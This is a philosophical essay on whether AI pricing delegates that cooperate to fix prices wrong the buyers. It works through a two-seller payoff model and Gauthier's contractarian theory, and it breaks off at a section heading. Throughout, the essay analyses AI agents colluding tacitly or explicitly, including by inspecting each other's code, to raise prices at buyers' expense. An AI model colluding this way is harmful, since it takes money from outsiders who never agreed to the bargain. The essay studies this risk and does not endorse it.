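# Cooperating AI Delegates as Cartels Against People Outside the Bargain

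## Background on AI delegates, mutual advantage and cartels

An AI delegate is an AI agent that bargains, sets prices or bids for a person or a firm, its principal. Delegates that cooperate with one another can make their principals better off. Sometimes they do so by making an outsider worse off, someone whom a bargain affects but who is not a party to it. Price-fixing is the textbook case. Antitrust law, which protects competition, forbids price-fixing among human sellers. Whether price-fixing is also morally wrong is an awkward question for mutual-advantage contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would accept because each gains from general compliance. The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of this view.

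### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each lets an AI delegate set its price. Buyers together demand Q = 100 − P units, where P is the lowest price on offer, and each unit costs 20 to make. Each delegate can charge either 60 or 40. If the prices are equal, the firms split the customers equally; otherwise, the cheaper firm gets them all.

At a price of 60, buyers take 40 units and the sellers make a profit of 40 on each, for a total of 1,600, or 800 per seller. At a price of 40, buyers take 60 units and the profit on each is 20, for a total of 1,200, or 600 per seller. If one seller charges 40 while its rival charges 60, it serves the whole market and earns 1,200, and the rival earns nothing.

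A delegate whose only aim is its own principal's profit will charge 40 whether the rival charges 40 or 60. If the rival charges 60, a price of 40 earns 1,200 and a price of 60 earns 800. If the rival charges 40, a price of 40 earns 600 and a price of 60 earns nothing. The rival's delegate faces the same payoffs, so both charge 40 and each seller earns 600, when each could have earned 800 if both had charged 60.

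Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. For the sellers, cooperating means charging 60 and defecting means charging 40.

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects who would both get off lightly if both kept silent. The story leaves out the public, which might prefer that one of them confess. The sellers' dilemma similarly leaves out the buyers. Economists measure buyers' gain from a market by their surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid for each unit and the price they pay, summed over all the units they buy. With this demand curve, the surplus is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 at a price of 60, and ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800 at a price of 40.

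| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 60 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 2,400 |
| A charges 40, B charges 60 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| A charges 60, B charges 40 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Both charge 40 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

When the sellers together raise the price from 40 to 60, they gain 400 in total and the buyers lose 1,000. Buyers pay 20 more for each of the 40 units still sold, which transfers 800 from them to the sellers. The other 20 units are no longer made, so buyers lose another 200 of surplus and sellers lose 400 of profit, which reduces the sellers' gain from 800 to 400. The 600 lost on those units goes to nobody.

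Restricting the delegates to two prices makes the example simpler than a real market and probably understates the harm to buyers. If the delegates could charge any price, each would have reason to undercut the other until the price fell close to 20, where buyers would have a surplus of 3,200. A single monopolist would charge exactly 60. Compared with a price of 20, the pact costs buyers 2,400 rather than 1,000, though the smaller figure is enough for the argument.

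An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. If only the sellers count, the outcome in which both charge 40 is not Pareto-optimal, since a joint move to 60 benefits each of them. If the buyers count as well, it is Pareto-optimal, because every other row of the table is worse for someone. The outcome in which both charge 60 is also Pareto-optimal, because any departure from it hurts at least one seller. All four rows are Pareto-optimal for the three parties, provided that money moves between them only through the price, so anyone who wants to condemn the price of 60 needs some further principle.

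### Delegates, cartels and collusion

AI agents already act for people in markets, though not yet on a large scale. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets, and they expect large populations of agents to serve as personal assistants or representatives. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) describe a market in which agents negotiate for creators and users over access to copyrighted works, credit and payment. They expect this bargaining to cost less than bargaining between people, and they list collusion as one way it could go wrong.

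In the pricing example, the delegates serve their principals very well, whereas the usual worry about agents is that they will serve their principals badly. A firm comparing a delegate that earns it 800 with one that earns it 600 would keep the first. Buyers would gain little from having their own delegates search for bargains, because when both sellers charge 60 there is no cheaper offer to find.

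A cartel is a group of competitors who jointly set prices, output or bids instead of competing. The example involves price-fixing. In bid-rigging, firms agree beforehand which of them will win a contract, and the others submit bids they intend to lose. In both cases, the sellers aim for a supracompetitive price, which is higher than the price they would get if they competed.

Collusion is the wider notion. Hammond and colleagues say it has no universal definition, but that people mostly use the word for cooperation that is kept secret and comes "at the expense of one or more other parties". Their standard example is firms that together charge consumers more than the competitive price. They add that classic cases of collusion tend to break some law, rule or ethical standard. Secrecy seems the least important of these features, and the expense is the one that matters to outsiders. Buyers who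 know about the pact still pay 60 if they have nowhere else to go, so they lose just as much.

Economists also distinguish explicit collusion, which the parties reach by communicating, from tacit collusion, which they sustain by reacting to each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives secret meetings and written agreements as examples of explicit collusion, and describes tacit collusion as firms watching and matching one another's moves. Our two delegates could collude explicitly by exchanging messages and settling on 60. They could also collude tacitly by setting prices every day and answering any cut to 40 with a cut of their own, until neither had anything to gain from cutting.

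The line between the two may not hold for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents may communicate in ways very different from humans, and that their decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through a message. Two delegates running on the same model might both arrive at 60 because they reason alike. It may also be hard to say that a simple pricing program intends anything, and existing law may not cover everything such programs do, depending on what courts count as an agreement.

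The same survey sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate but should not. It calls AI collusion the problem of "unwanted cooperation". That is a sensible label for a research field, but it doesn't specify who objects to the cooperation. The two sellers want the price of 60, so calling their pact unwanted takes the buyers' side, or society's, without yet giving a reason for doing so.

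Hammond and colleagues' remedies for conflict include cooperative dispositions, better ways for agents to make credible commitments, and mutual transparency. They also discuss some decision theorists' argument that an agent facing a close copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. All of these would help two people settle a damaging quarrel, but they would also help two sellers hold the price at 60. I do not see how making a delegate good at settling quarrels would by itself make it bad at fixing prices.

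A cartel is vulnerable because each member can gain by cheating. In the example, a seller that cuts its price to 40 while the other stays at 60 takes 1,200 instead of 800. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* lists strong internal monitoring and credible punishment among the conditions for stable collusion. Sellers who could trust each other to keep the pact would need less monitoring and punishment, and such trust is a central subject of Gauthier's moral theory.

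### Morality as mutual advantage

Contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes them from contractualists, who follow Kant in asking that moral principles be justifiable to each person. A contractualist can immediately ask how the sellers would justify a price of 60 to the buyers. Contractarians follow Hobbes. They start with people who care mainly about their own interests and try to show that such people would still have reason to accept moral limits. Because contractarians want to persuade people who have no particular concern for others, they cannot start by assuming that the sellers care what happens to the buyers.

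*No Need for Morality* (Gauthier, 1982) explains why a self-interested person would accept any limit by comparing two properties of an outcome. An outcome is an equilibrium if each person's behavior is the best response to everyone else's, and an optimum if it is Pareto-optimal. When an equilibrium is not an optimum, people who each pursue their own gain end up with less than they could all have had, and a shared constraint can leave them all better off. Gauthier sees no need for morality when the equilibrium is also an optimum. His example is the perfectly competitive market, which he calls a "morally free zone" in *Morals by agreement* (1986), the book that sets out his full theory.

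Two sellers who can choose between 60 and 40 are not in such a market. In Gauthier's ideal, no individual can affect the price, and there are no externalities, which are effects on people who are outside a transaction or take part in it unwillingly. He warns that real markets seldom meet these conditions. The moral exemption therefore does not cover the cartel. But it is not obvious what morality should then require, because for the sellers considered alone, the equilibrium is 40 and the optimum is 60, and a moral constraint is supposed to close that kind of gap.

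Agreeing to close the gap is easier than keeping the agreement. Hobbes's "Foole" accepts that it is rational to make agreements but asks why it should be rational to keep them. Gauthier replies by distinguishing two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what best serves its own interest, given what others do. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them, even when it would gain more by cheating. In the pricing example, two straightforward maximizers earn 600 each, while two constrained maximizers who recognize each other earn 800 each. Gauthier argues that, under certain conditions, this advantage makes constraint the more rational disposition.

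He also proposes a rule for dividing the gains, called minimax relative concession. Each party's concession is measured as a share of what that party could have gained, and the parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose the sellers can split the 1,600 as they like, perhaps by sharing out customers unevenly. Each can count on 600 without a pact, so the most either can claim is 1,000. With an equal split, each gives up 200 of a possible gain of 400, or one half. Any other split makes one of them concede more than half. The rule therefore gives each seller 800, which is what they get if both charge 60.

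According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier had revised parts of this by 2013. He now described the parties as rational cooperators rather than as maximizers bargaining with each other. They choose the Pareto-optimal outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is its actual gain from cooperation divided by the most it could have gained. For each seller this is (800 − 600) / (1,000 − 600), again one half, and any other split would again leave one seller with less. The revision makes no difference to the two sellers as long as they are the only parties.

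Besides a disposition and a rule of division, Gauthier's theory includes a proviso that forbids worsening others' situation except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) quotes the proviso from Gauthier's book. How much it forbids depends on the baseline for "worse". Gauthier also presents morality as the object of a universal agreement, which suggests that a private deal between two firms may not be the relevant bargain.

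Critics have long objected that contractarianism leaves out people who have nothing to offer the others, or at least no way to disrupt their cooperation. The Stanford entry mentions the severely disabled, the global poor and animals. Buyers do have something to offer, since the sellers would earn nothing without their money. They are outsiders only to the agreement that sets the prices they pay. If the theory cannot protect even them, the problem extends well beyond the cases critics usually raise.

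Gauthier borrows from the philosopher Kurt Baier the idea that moral rules overrule self-interest when doing so is "in the interest of everyone alike". The pact meets that description for the two sellers. Each limited its pursuit of profit, passing up the extra 400 that cheating would have brought, and they divided the proceeds according to Gauthier's rule. The buyers, who are 1,000 worse off, were never asked. If the sellers acted well by the standard of mutual advantage, it is unclear what ground that standard gives for objecting to the pact.

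## Why a constrained maximizer has reason to join a cartel

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements that benefit them all. His conclusion also applies to price-fixing. Competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, and constrained maximizers cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas when they meet other constrained maximizers. So two constrained maximizers who sell the same product, and who recognize each other as constrained maximizers, will fix the price.

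This argument does not require the sellers to be kind to each other. Wiley (1988), in *Reciprocal Altruism as a Felony*, writes that firms fix prices "strictly for the money". He calls their strategy reciprocity, meaning that a firm does something that is profitable only if its competitors do something similar. A constrained maximizer's cooperation is conditional in much the same way. To resist the conclusion, a defender of Gauthier has to deny that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, deny that constraint benefits them in one, or show that the disposition excludes this kind of agreement.

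### Competition as cooperation that did not happen

The sellers' choice between 60 and 40 is a prisoner's dilemma. Pettit (*The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*) thinks that such dilemmas, or at least potential ones, are common in everyday life, and his examples include companies competing over prices and markets.

Talking alone does not free the sellers from the dilemma. Pettit notes that each prisoner could promise to stay silent and would still do better by confessing, unless he cares about keeping promises. Similarly, two delegates could exchange messages and agree on 60, but either could then earn 1,200 instead of 800 by breaking the agreement. They need a reason to keep their word, and Gauthier claims to supply one.

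The legal philosopher Jules Coleman used the same payoffs to argue, in "Competition and Cooperation" (1987) and again in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), that competition results from failed cooperation among producers. They would all prefer everyone to charge more than marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, but each does best to sell at marginal cost whatever the others charge. Fixing prices would require a joint strategy, and producers end up with competitive prices when they fail to adopt one. Coleman was attacking the assumption that competition comes first and that cooperation needs a justification only where markets fail. He thought it just as plausible that cooperation comes first and competition arises where it fails.

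Walt, in *The Relation Between Competition and Cooperation*, rejects Coleman's explanation of competition as failed cooperation, though he doesn't dispute the payoffs. He argues that a failure to cooperate is not an event, so it cannot cause anything. The fact that the sellers are not in Paris, for example, does not explain their prices. If Coleman means only that competition has a necessary condition, then "failed" is the wrong word. Competitive pricing requires the absence of price-fixing, but sellers who never tried to fix prices have not failed at it. Walt adds that whether competition is better reconstructed as failed price-fixing or as plain self-interest depends partly on facts about the sellers, such as how much their reputations matter, how likely they are to deal with each other again, and how they reason.

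Walt seems right about the explanation, but the argument for the cartel requires only that both sellers would gain from a joint price of 60 and that neither has reason to charge 60 alone. His point about how sellers reason somewhat helps the argument, because a firm that picks a delegate also picks a way of reasoning, so sellers who had never thought of a pact could acquire delegates that look for one.

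Whether the missing pact counts as a failure also depends on who is judging. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) treats many social norms as solutions to prisoner's dilemmas. According to Sunstein's review, the book's central argument is that people in such a dilemma cannot easily reach the outcome that benefits them all without a norm backed by sanctions. Paying income tax and keeping promises are among the examples. But Ullmann-Margalit also discusses norms for keeping people in a prisoner's dilemma. A law against price-fixing is such a norm. Its sanctions are meant to stop competing sellers from reaching their best joint outcome.

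According to Ullmann-Margalit, a norm matters more when the group in the dilemma is large and indeterminate and when the dilemma comes up often. Two sellers who know each other are a small, definite group, so they may well cooperate without a norm. The buyers are a large, indeterminate group and would need a good deal of organizing before they could respond to the pact with a boycott.

Calling an agreement "cooperation" can easily obscure who pays for it. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a classroom game in which the economist Daniel Hamermesh auctions a $20 bill to eight students and splits the money evenly among those who tie for the highest bid. If all eight agree on the same tiny bid, each gets about $2.50. A student who breaks the agreement and bids slightly more gets nearly the whole $20. The students cooperate by rigging the bids, at Hamermesh's expense. Pettit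 says that the study of such dilemmas can teach us "what we are doing right when we succeed in co-operating". That is true for the students, but an auctioneer would be more interested in how to prevent their cooperation.

The better objection to the premise is that real sellers usually meet more than once. Pettit argues that two parties who expect to keep meeting indefinitely face only a potential dilemma, because each can cooperate as long as the other did last time and punish any lapse. Straightforward maximizers who set prices every day may therefore be able to collude without any special disposition, which would still harm buyers. Constrained maximization makes the most difference where repetition does little to sustain collusion, as with a single large contract or a market that one firm is about to leave. It also matters when both sellers know which round will be the last. Nobody can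 punish cheating in the last round, so straightforward maximizers will cheat then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier's reply to the Foole compares dispositions rather than single acts. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes Gauthier's full definition of a constrained maximizer. She is ready to join a joint strategy if, were everyone to follow it, she would do at least as well as if everyone acted individually, and nearly as well as she would under minimax relative concession. She acts on this readiness only if, given how likely the others are to cooperate, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. A seller with this disposition therefore considers whether she can expect more than 600 from the pact, and disregards the 1,200 she could get by cheating.

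Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward delegate then always earns 600, while a constrained delegate averages 700 if half its rivals are constrained. If there is any chance of meeting another constrained delegate, a constrained delegate earns more on average than a straightforward one.

People are not that easy to read, so Gauthier also considers people who are translucent. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains that translucent people have a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of decision-maker another person is. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes make mistakes, and in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier works out how many they can make and still benefit from constraint.

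Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other when they meet. If they do, both charge 60. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a constrained one while the straightforward one recognizes it as constrained. In that case, the constrained seller charges 60 and its rival charges 40. In every other meeting, both charge 40.

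A constrained maximizer can count on 600 as a starting point. With probability rp it meets a constrained rival and they recognize each other, which adds 200. With probability (1 − r)q a straightforward rival exploits it, which costs it 600. Its expected profit is therefore

600 + 200rp − 600(1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 600. With probability rq it meets a constrained maximizer that it can exploit, which adds another 600, so its expected profit is

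600 + 600rq.

The constrained maximizer does better if 200rp > 600(1 − r)q + 600rq. The right side equals 600q, so the condition simplifies to p/q > 3/r.

Gauthier's general condition covers any prisoner's dilemma. He scales the payoffs so that successful cheating is worth 1 and the victim of cheating gets 0. If u″ is the payoff from mutual cooperation and u′ the payoff when neither party cooperates, constraint pays if

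p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Dividing the sellers' profits by 1,200 gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/2. The fraction (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating, both measured relative to ordinary competition, and it equals (1/2)/(1/6), or 3. The rest of the right-hand side reflects what constrained maximizers lose to straightforward ones, and equals 3(1 − r)/r. The sum is 3/r, as before.

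If half the population is constrained, p must be more than six times q. The table shows expected profits for that case when two constrained sellers recognize each other nine times out of ten.

| Chance of exploitation, q | p/q | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 660 | 630 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 645 | 645 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 630 | 660 |

A ratio of six is demanding for human beings, and the threshold climbs quickly when constrained maximizers are rare. If they are a tenth of the population, p/q must exceed 30. Mintoff discusses the objection that Gauthier treats other people's dispositions as given when he asks which disposition to choose. The objection matters in practice here, because firms that copy the highest-earning delegate will change r. If p/q is 6, constrained delegates earn less than straightforward ones while they are in the minority and more once they are in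 the majority. Whichever kind is more common will tend to spread, so constrained delegates would have trouble getting established but would be hard to displace afterwards.

The threshold is also lower where competition is fiercer. Suppose again that the delegates can charge any price, so that competition leaves them almost no profit. A pact at 60 still earns each seller 800, while a cheat who charges just under 60 takes almost all of the 1,600. Then u″ is about 1/2 and u′ is about 0, so the threshold falls to about 2, however few constrained maximizers there are. A seller that keeps the pact while its rival cheats earns nothing, but it would have earned almost nothing under competition. Buyers also lose more from a pact in this market, so the sellers' case for constraint is stronger where constraint harms buyers more.

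The condition leaves out the buyers' loss. Its probabilities describe how sellers recognize one another, and u′ and u″ are sellers' payoffs, so the threshold would stay the same if the buyers' loss doubled while profits did not change. Gauthier could fairly reply that he is testing whether a disposition benefits the person who has it, not whether every agreement she makes is just. But that benefit is his reason for adopting the disposition, so any limit that protects the buyers must have another source.

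AI delegates might meet the condition more easily than people do. Firms could let their delegates inspect one another's code or instructions, which would raise p and lower q. If q reached zero, nobody could exploit a constrained delegate, and constraint would be the better strategy at any positive r and p. It is uncertain how much firms would disclose, since a seller that reveals how its delegate sets prices may also show rivals how to undercut it.

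Recognition might not be enough, either. If two constrained maximizers will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, neither can work out what to expect just from knowing this about the other. Mintoff compares them to two people each waiting for the other to move first. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggests looking for a separate property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. Sellers can display that property fairly easily. If one delegate posts a price of 60 and the other matches it, each then has some evidence about the other.

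In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) raises a different question about whether a person who rationally acquires the disposition still acts rationally when she follows it. If the disposition is a mechanism that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time, MacIntosh doubts that her cooperation is rational or voluntary. If it is a new preference for cooperating with people who share it, she is doing what she most wants, and it is hard to see what constrains her. MacIntosh thinks the preference interpretation fits Gauthier best.

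The mechanism interpretation is much less troubling for a firm that uses a delegate. The firm can have good reason to install software that will keep the pact, and nobody has to decide whether the software is acting voluntarily. But now the firm is tempted to break the pact. It might install a constrained delegate, wait until the rival has committed to 60, and then replace the delegate with one that charges 40. Being able to read a delegate is therefore of little use to a rival that can't also tell whether the delegate's principal will leave it in place.

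### Fair and optimal for whom?

Gauthier's best reply to the cartel is that a constrained maximizer cooperates only in ways that "followed by all, would yield nearly optimal and fair outcomes", a phrase MacIntosh quotes. If a price of 60 is unfair, or well short of optimal, she is not committed to it and the argument for the cartel fails. The reply therefore depends on whether the outcome must be fair and optimal for the parties to the agreement or for everyone it affects.

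If only the parties count, the pact qualifies, and some of the text favors this narrower reading. In a passage that Mintoff quotes, the constrained maximizer estimates how likely it is that "others involved in the prospective practice or interaction" will cooperate. These others seem to be people who could either do their part or fail to do it. Buyers have no part in a price pact, so they can neither keep it nor break it. If they count as involved because the money comes from them, it is unclear what their cooperation would be, since paying 60 without complaint presumably would not qualify.

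Gauthier's text also contains evidence for the wider reading. He calls an outcome sub-optimal when some alternative "would benefit everyone", and his universal agreement would include the buyers.

Even when the buyers are counted, a price of 60 is still Pareto-optimal for the three parties unless the buyers can compensate the sellers directly. If they could, they might pay a lump sum of 500 in return for a price of 40. The sellers would then have 1,700 instead of 1,600, and the buyers 1,300 instead of 800. Compared with that deal, the pact wastes 600 out of 3,000, which is hard to call nearly optimal. But a rule that protects buyers by having them pay sellers not to collude resembles a protection racket. Protecting the buyers must therefore depend mostly on fairness, and what would be fair to them depends on what they could claim in a bargain that included them.

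Even if "fair" means fair to everyone affected, Gauthier would still need to show that a self-interested agent has reason to adopt such a demanding disposition. He does argue for a demanding one, which he calls narrow compliance. A narrowly compliant agent joins a cooperative scheme only if it gets at least a fair share of the benefits, whereas a broadly compliant agent accepts any net gain. As Koons presents the argument, broad compliance invites other people to demand most of the benefits, and narrow compliance discourages them. This gives an agent a reason to insist on fair treatment for itself. A seller that receives half of a cartel's profit is already treated fairly by its partner, so it has no similar reason to insist on fair treatment for the buyers.

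Refusing the pact would also reduce the delegate's earnings. A delegate that rejects every deal that is unfair to buyers earns 600 against a rival that recognizes it, while a less scrupulous delegate could have earned 800. A purely self-interested principal will want the scrupulous delegate only if its scruples lead to at least 200 in gains elsewhere.

Even the self-regarding kind of narrow compliance may be unstable. Koons discusses an objection by Jody Kraus and Coleman, who argue that narrowly compliant agents deter unfair demands by giving up the gains from unfair deals, while broadly compliant agents benefit from the deterrence and take those deals as well. Koons works through a three-player game in which a player never does worse by choosing broad compliance over narrow compliance, and sometimes does better. He proposes that narrowly compliant agents should refuse to deal with anyone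 who is not narrowly compliant in the same way. In his revised game, universal narrow compliance becomes stable, because an agent that accepts an unfair deal loses its fair ones. But the game also has stable outcomes in which two players demand unfair shares and the third accepts this.

A similar rule could in principle protect the buyers. If suppliers, lenders and customers refused to deal with any firm whose delegate would join a cartel, joining one might cost the firm more than the 200 it gained. These trading partners would have to identify such delegates, and enough partners would have to give up profitable business with the firm. In the example, the buyers have nobody else to buy from, so a complete boycott would cost them the surplus of 800 they still get at a price of 60.

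In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier also changed his account of why cooperation is rational, replacing constrained maximization with what he calls Pareto-optimization. A review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that the orthodox theory of rational choice should give way to one "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation". His rational agents now base their reasons for action on the fair and Pareto-optimal outcome, as long as they expect others to do the same. His central idea is that it cannot be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get if they acted together.

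Two sellers who earn 600 each when they could have earned 800 each are a group of that kind. On the orthodox theory, each can defend a price of 40 as the best reply to the other's price. The revised theory rejects that defense, so it seems to strengthen the case for the pact as long as the sellers are the relevant group. Including the buyers would change the verdict, or at least reopen it, but the principle applies to groups of any size and does not specify which one the sellers should consider. Gauthier evidently has a much larger group in mind, since he asks what terms of interaction people would choose together with their fellow humans. That question concerns the content of a universal agreement, and it would have to be answered before the revised disposition could require a seller to refuse the pact.

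*The Gauthier Contract* (2017) argues that, even with these revisions, the theory gives less practical guidance than Gauthier assumes. The article is about citizens who withdraw from civic life, but the theory would also be of limited help to a seller considering a price pact, because she would have to know whom to include before she could apply it.

### Cartels and group egoism

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a more general version of this trouble, which he called the problem of group egoism. *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* (1998), a chapter in a volume of essays for Kavka, explains his reasoning. Theories like Gauthier's appeal to reciprocity: you should comply with moral constraints because this encourages other people to cooperate with you, and you need their cooperation. But a person needs, in the chapter's words, "only enough suitably placed" others, not everyone. If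 members of a powerful group need one another but don't need anyone in a weak group, reciprocity gives them no reason to treat the weak group well. Its writer, a sympathizer, has long thought that this type of contractarianism offers the best account of justice and admits that its implications are "clearly revisionist".

Buyers are not quite the weak group that Kavka had in mind, since the sellers need their money, but the sellers can do without their goodwill. In the example, buyers can respond to a higher price only by buying less, and the sellers still gain from the pact when they do.

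Competing sellers gain the power of a cartel by making a pact and keeping it. Kavka's problem, by contrast, arises when one group is already strong enough to do without another. Two competing sellers do not start in that position, because either would lose all its customers by charging more than the other. Here, the disposition that was supposed to give self-interested agents a reason for moral restraint creates a group strong enough to ignore the buyers. Koons has a related worry about Gauthier's theory. He suggests that when a bargain involves more than two people, the possibility of coalitions among some of them raises new problems for the rationality of justice.

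A could also form a coalition with the buyers, who would promise it all their business in return for a price of 40. If B still charged 60, A would earn 1,200 and the buyers would have a surplus of 1,800, so both would be better off than under the cartel. A straightforward maximizer would accept this offer even if it had already promised B to charge 60. A constrained maximizer that had made the same promise would turn the buyers down. It might have made and kept an agreement with the buyers instead if they had come to it first, but two sellers can reach an agreement much more easily than a whole market of buyers can.

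## Whether the ban on worsening others forbids a cartel

Gauthier's theory also limits self-interest regardless of whether anyone is disposed to cooperate. His proviso, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening someone else's, applies before any agreement and determines what each person may bring to the bargain. If the proviso rules out price-fixing, the two sellers had no right to make their pact, and it hardly matters that they would keep it.

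Gauthier takes the proviso from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people may claim unowned land only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso bans worsening another person's situation except to avoid a loss of one's own. In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* (chapter VII) that Lehning quotes, Gauthier restates this as a ban on "bettering one's situation through interaction" when the interaction "worsens the situation of another". Merely failing to improve someone's situation does not violate the ban. To decide whether I have worsened your situation, Gauthier compares it with "the outcome that you would expect in my absence".

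As Hubin and Lambeth (1988) explain in *Providing for Rights*, I violate the proviso only if I both worsen your situation and better my own through interacting with you. I worsen your situation if you would have been better off without me, and I better my own if I prefer the outcome to what I would have had without you. In Gauthier's example, a fisher who lives upstream dumps waste in the river and kills many of the fish downstream. He harms the fisher who lives there, but he does not violate the proviso, because he would have been just as well off if the lower river had been empty. As Torek (1994) says in *Liberties, Not Rights*, the proviso forbids only gaining by harming people.

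The two sellers gain from dealing with the buyers, since without the buyers they would earn nothing. Whether they also worsen the buyers' situation depends on what we leave out of the imagined situation we compare it with.

| Imagined away | Buyers' surplus without it | Buyers' surplus under the pact | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 0 | 800 | None |
| One seller | 800 | 800 | None |
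| The pact | 1,800 | 800 | 1,000 |

The pact harms the buyers only in comparison with a market where both sellers are present but have no agreement. If both sellers were absent, there would be no product to buy, and if only one were absent, the other would be a monopolist and still charge 60.

### The sellers or their agreement

Gauthier's wording favors a baseline without the sellers over one that removes only their pact. He writes of "my absence", and in another passage that Lehning quotes, the base point is "the absence of the other party to the interaction". This suits the proviso's purpose, which is to establish what people have before they bargain. Without the sellers, a buyer could not get the product at any price. Removing only the pact assumes that she already has a claim to competing offers, and it is hard to see where that claim would come from.

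Taking away only the agreement could also rule out too much, since a pact is one of several ways sellers can raise the price. If one of the two sellers retires, the other will charge 60, and the buyers will have 1,000 less than if she had stayed. Few people would say she wronged the buyers by retiring.

On the other hand, comparing how people fare with how they would fare in someone's absence can excuse conduct that the proviso ought to forbid. Hubin and Lambeth describe a cruel slave-owner whose only neighbor is even crueler. Without him, his slaves would belong to the neighbor, so by Gauthier's measure he does not worsen their situation. They conclude that parasites "who protect their hosts from worse parasites" do not violate the proviso. Each of our sellers has a similar excuse, since the other would charge 60 anyway.

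The natural fix is to apply the ban to the slave-owners as a group. If both owners were absent, the slaves would be free, so the owners together make them worse off. But this fix doesn't protect the buyers, because they would have no product if both sellers were absent.

Hubin and Lambeth also ask how long the imagined absence should last. If it lasts a lifetime, parents would have to treat a child terribly before they worsened its situation, because without them it would not exist. The length of the absence can matter to buyers too. Suppose a buyer values one unit at 80 and spends 30 adapting her machinery to it, expecting to pay 40 and end up 10 ahead. If the pact raises the price to 60, she still buys, because she has already spent the 30, and she ends up 10 behind. Had the sellers never existed, she would have kept her 30, so the pact leaves her 10 worse off. Had they vanished just after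 she adapted the machinery, she would have lost the whole 30, so the pact leaves her 20 better off. Buyers who have committed themselves to a product may therefore have a complaint under the proviso even if other buyers do not.

Gauthier does not always use absence as the base point. In one of his examples, which Torek discusses, several families on an island have used all the land in common, and Eve wants exclusive use of some of it. Gauthier compares her situation after the enclosure with "the system of common use", rather than with what she would have if the other families were absent. If an existing practice can serve as the base point, the buyers could argue that their base point is the competitive market.

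This is probably their best argument from Gauthier's text, but it has two weaknesses. The islanders could use the land whether or not Eve existed, whereas nobody could buy at 40 unless sellers offered that price. The argument would also make the verdict depend on the market's history. Buyers who had paid 40 for years could object to a new pact, but buyers in a market that began as a cartel could not, although both groups pay the same price. When Torek himself discusses a later step in Gauthier's argument about Eve, he keeps the original baseline, which is how a person would fare without the interaction.

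Even if the buyers won this argument, the sellers could appeal to the proviso's exception for people who would otherwise worsen their own situation. The sellers in the example cannot use it, because they profit from the buyers even under competition. Firms that were losing money might have a better case. If they could stop their losses only by closing or by fixing prices, fixing prices would harm buyers less. Torek notes that people who rely on the exception must minimize the harm to others. Hubin and Lambeth object that Gauthier does not also require the harm to be proportionate to the loss avoided, so avoiding a small loss to the sellers could excuse a very large one to the buyers.

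Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) discusses an owner who might seem to resemble a cartel. He owns the only well in a desert that hasn't dried up, and he may not charge whatever he likes for the water. Nozick compares other people's situation with one in which nobody had taken the well and they could draw the water themselves. But he thinks a medical researcher who makes a new drug from readily available materials may set his own terms, because the researcher hasn't deprived anyone of anything.

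The sellers resemble the researcher as long as nobody would have the product without them. Suppose instead that they own the only two wells, and that anyone could draw water at a cost of 20 per unit if the wells had no owners. The buyers would then have a surplus of 3,200, and the pact leaves them 2,400 below that baseline. Nozick explicitly applies his limit to owners who act together. But even if the owners competed at 40, the buyers would have only 1,800, which is 1,400 below the baseline. The buyers' complaint is therefore mainly about who controls the water, although collusion increases their loss.

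A firm that fixes prices through an AI delegate is in the same position under the proviso as one that fixes them itself. The principals receive the profits, so they are the ones who better their situation by dealing with the buyers. Gauthier's comparison is therefore with a market that lacks the principals, and that market also lacks the product. Buyers might argue that the delegates have worsened their situation if the sellers' managers would have competed at 40 when setting the prices themselves, since buyers would then have had 1,800. But that comparison removes only the delegates and leaves the principals in the market.

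### Shifted costs and worse offers

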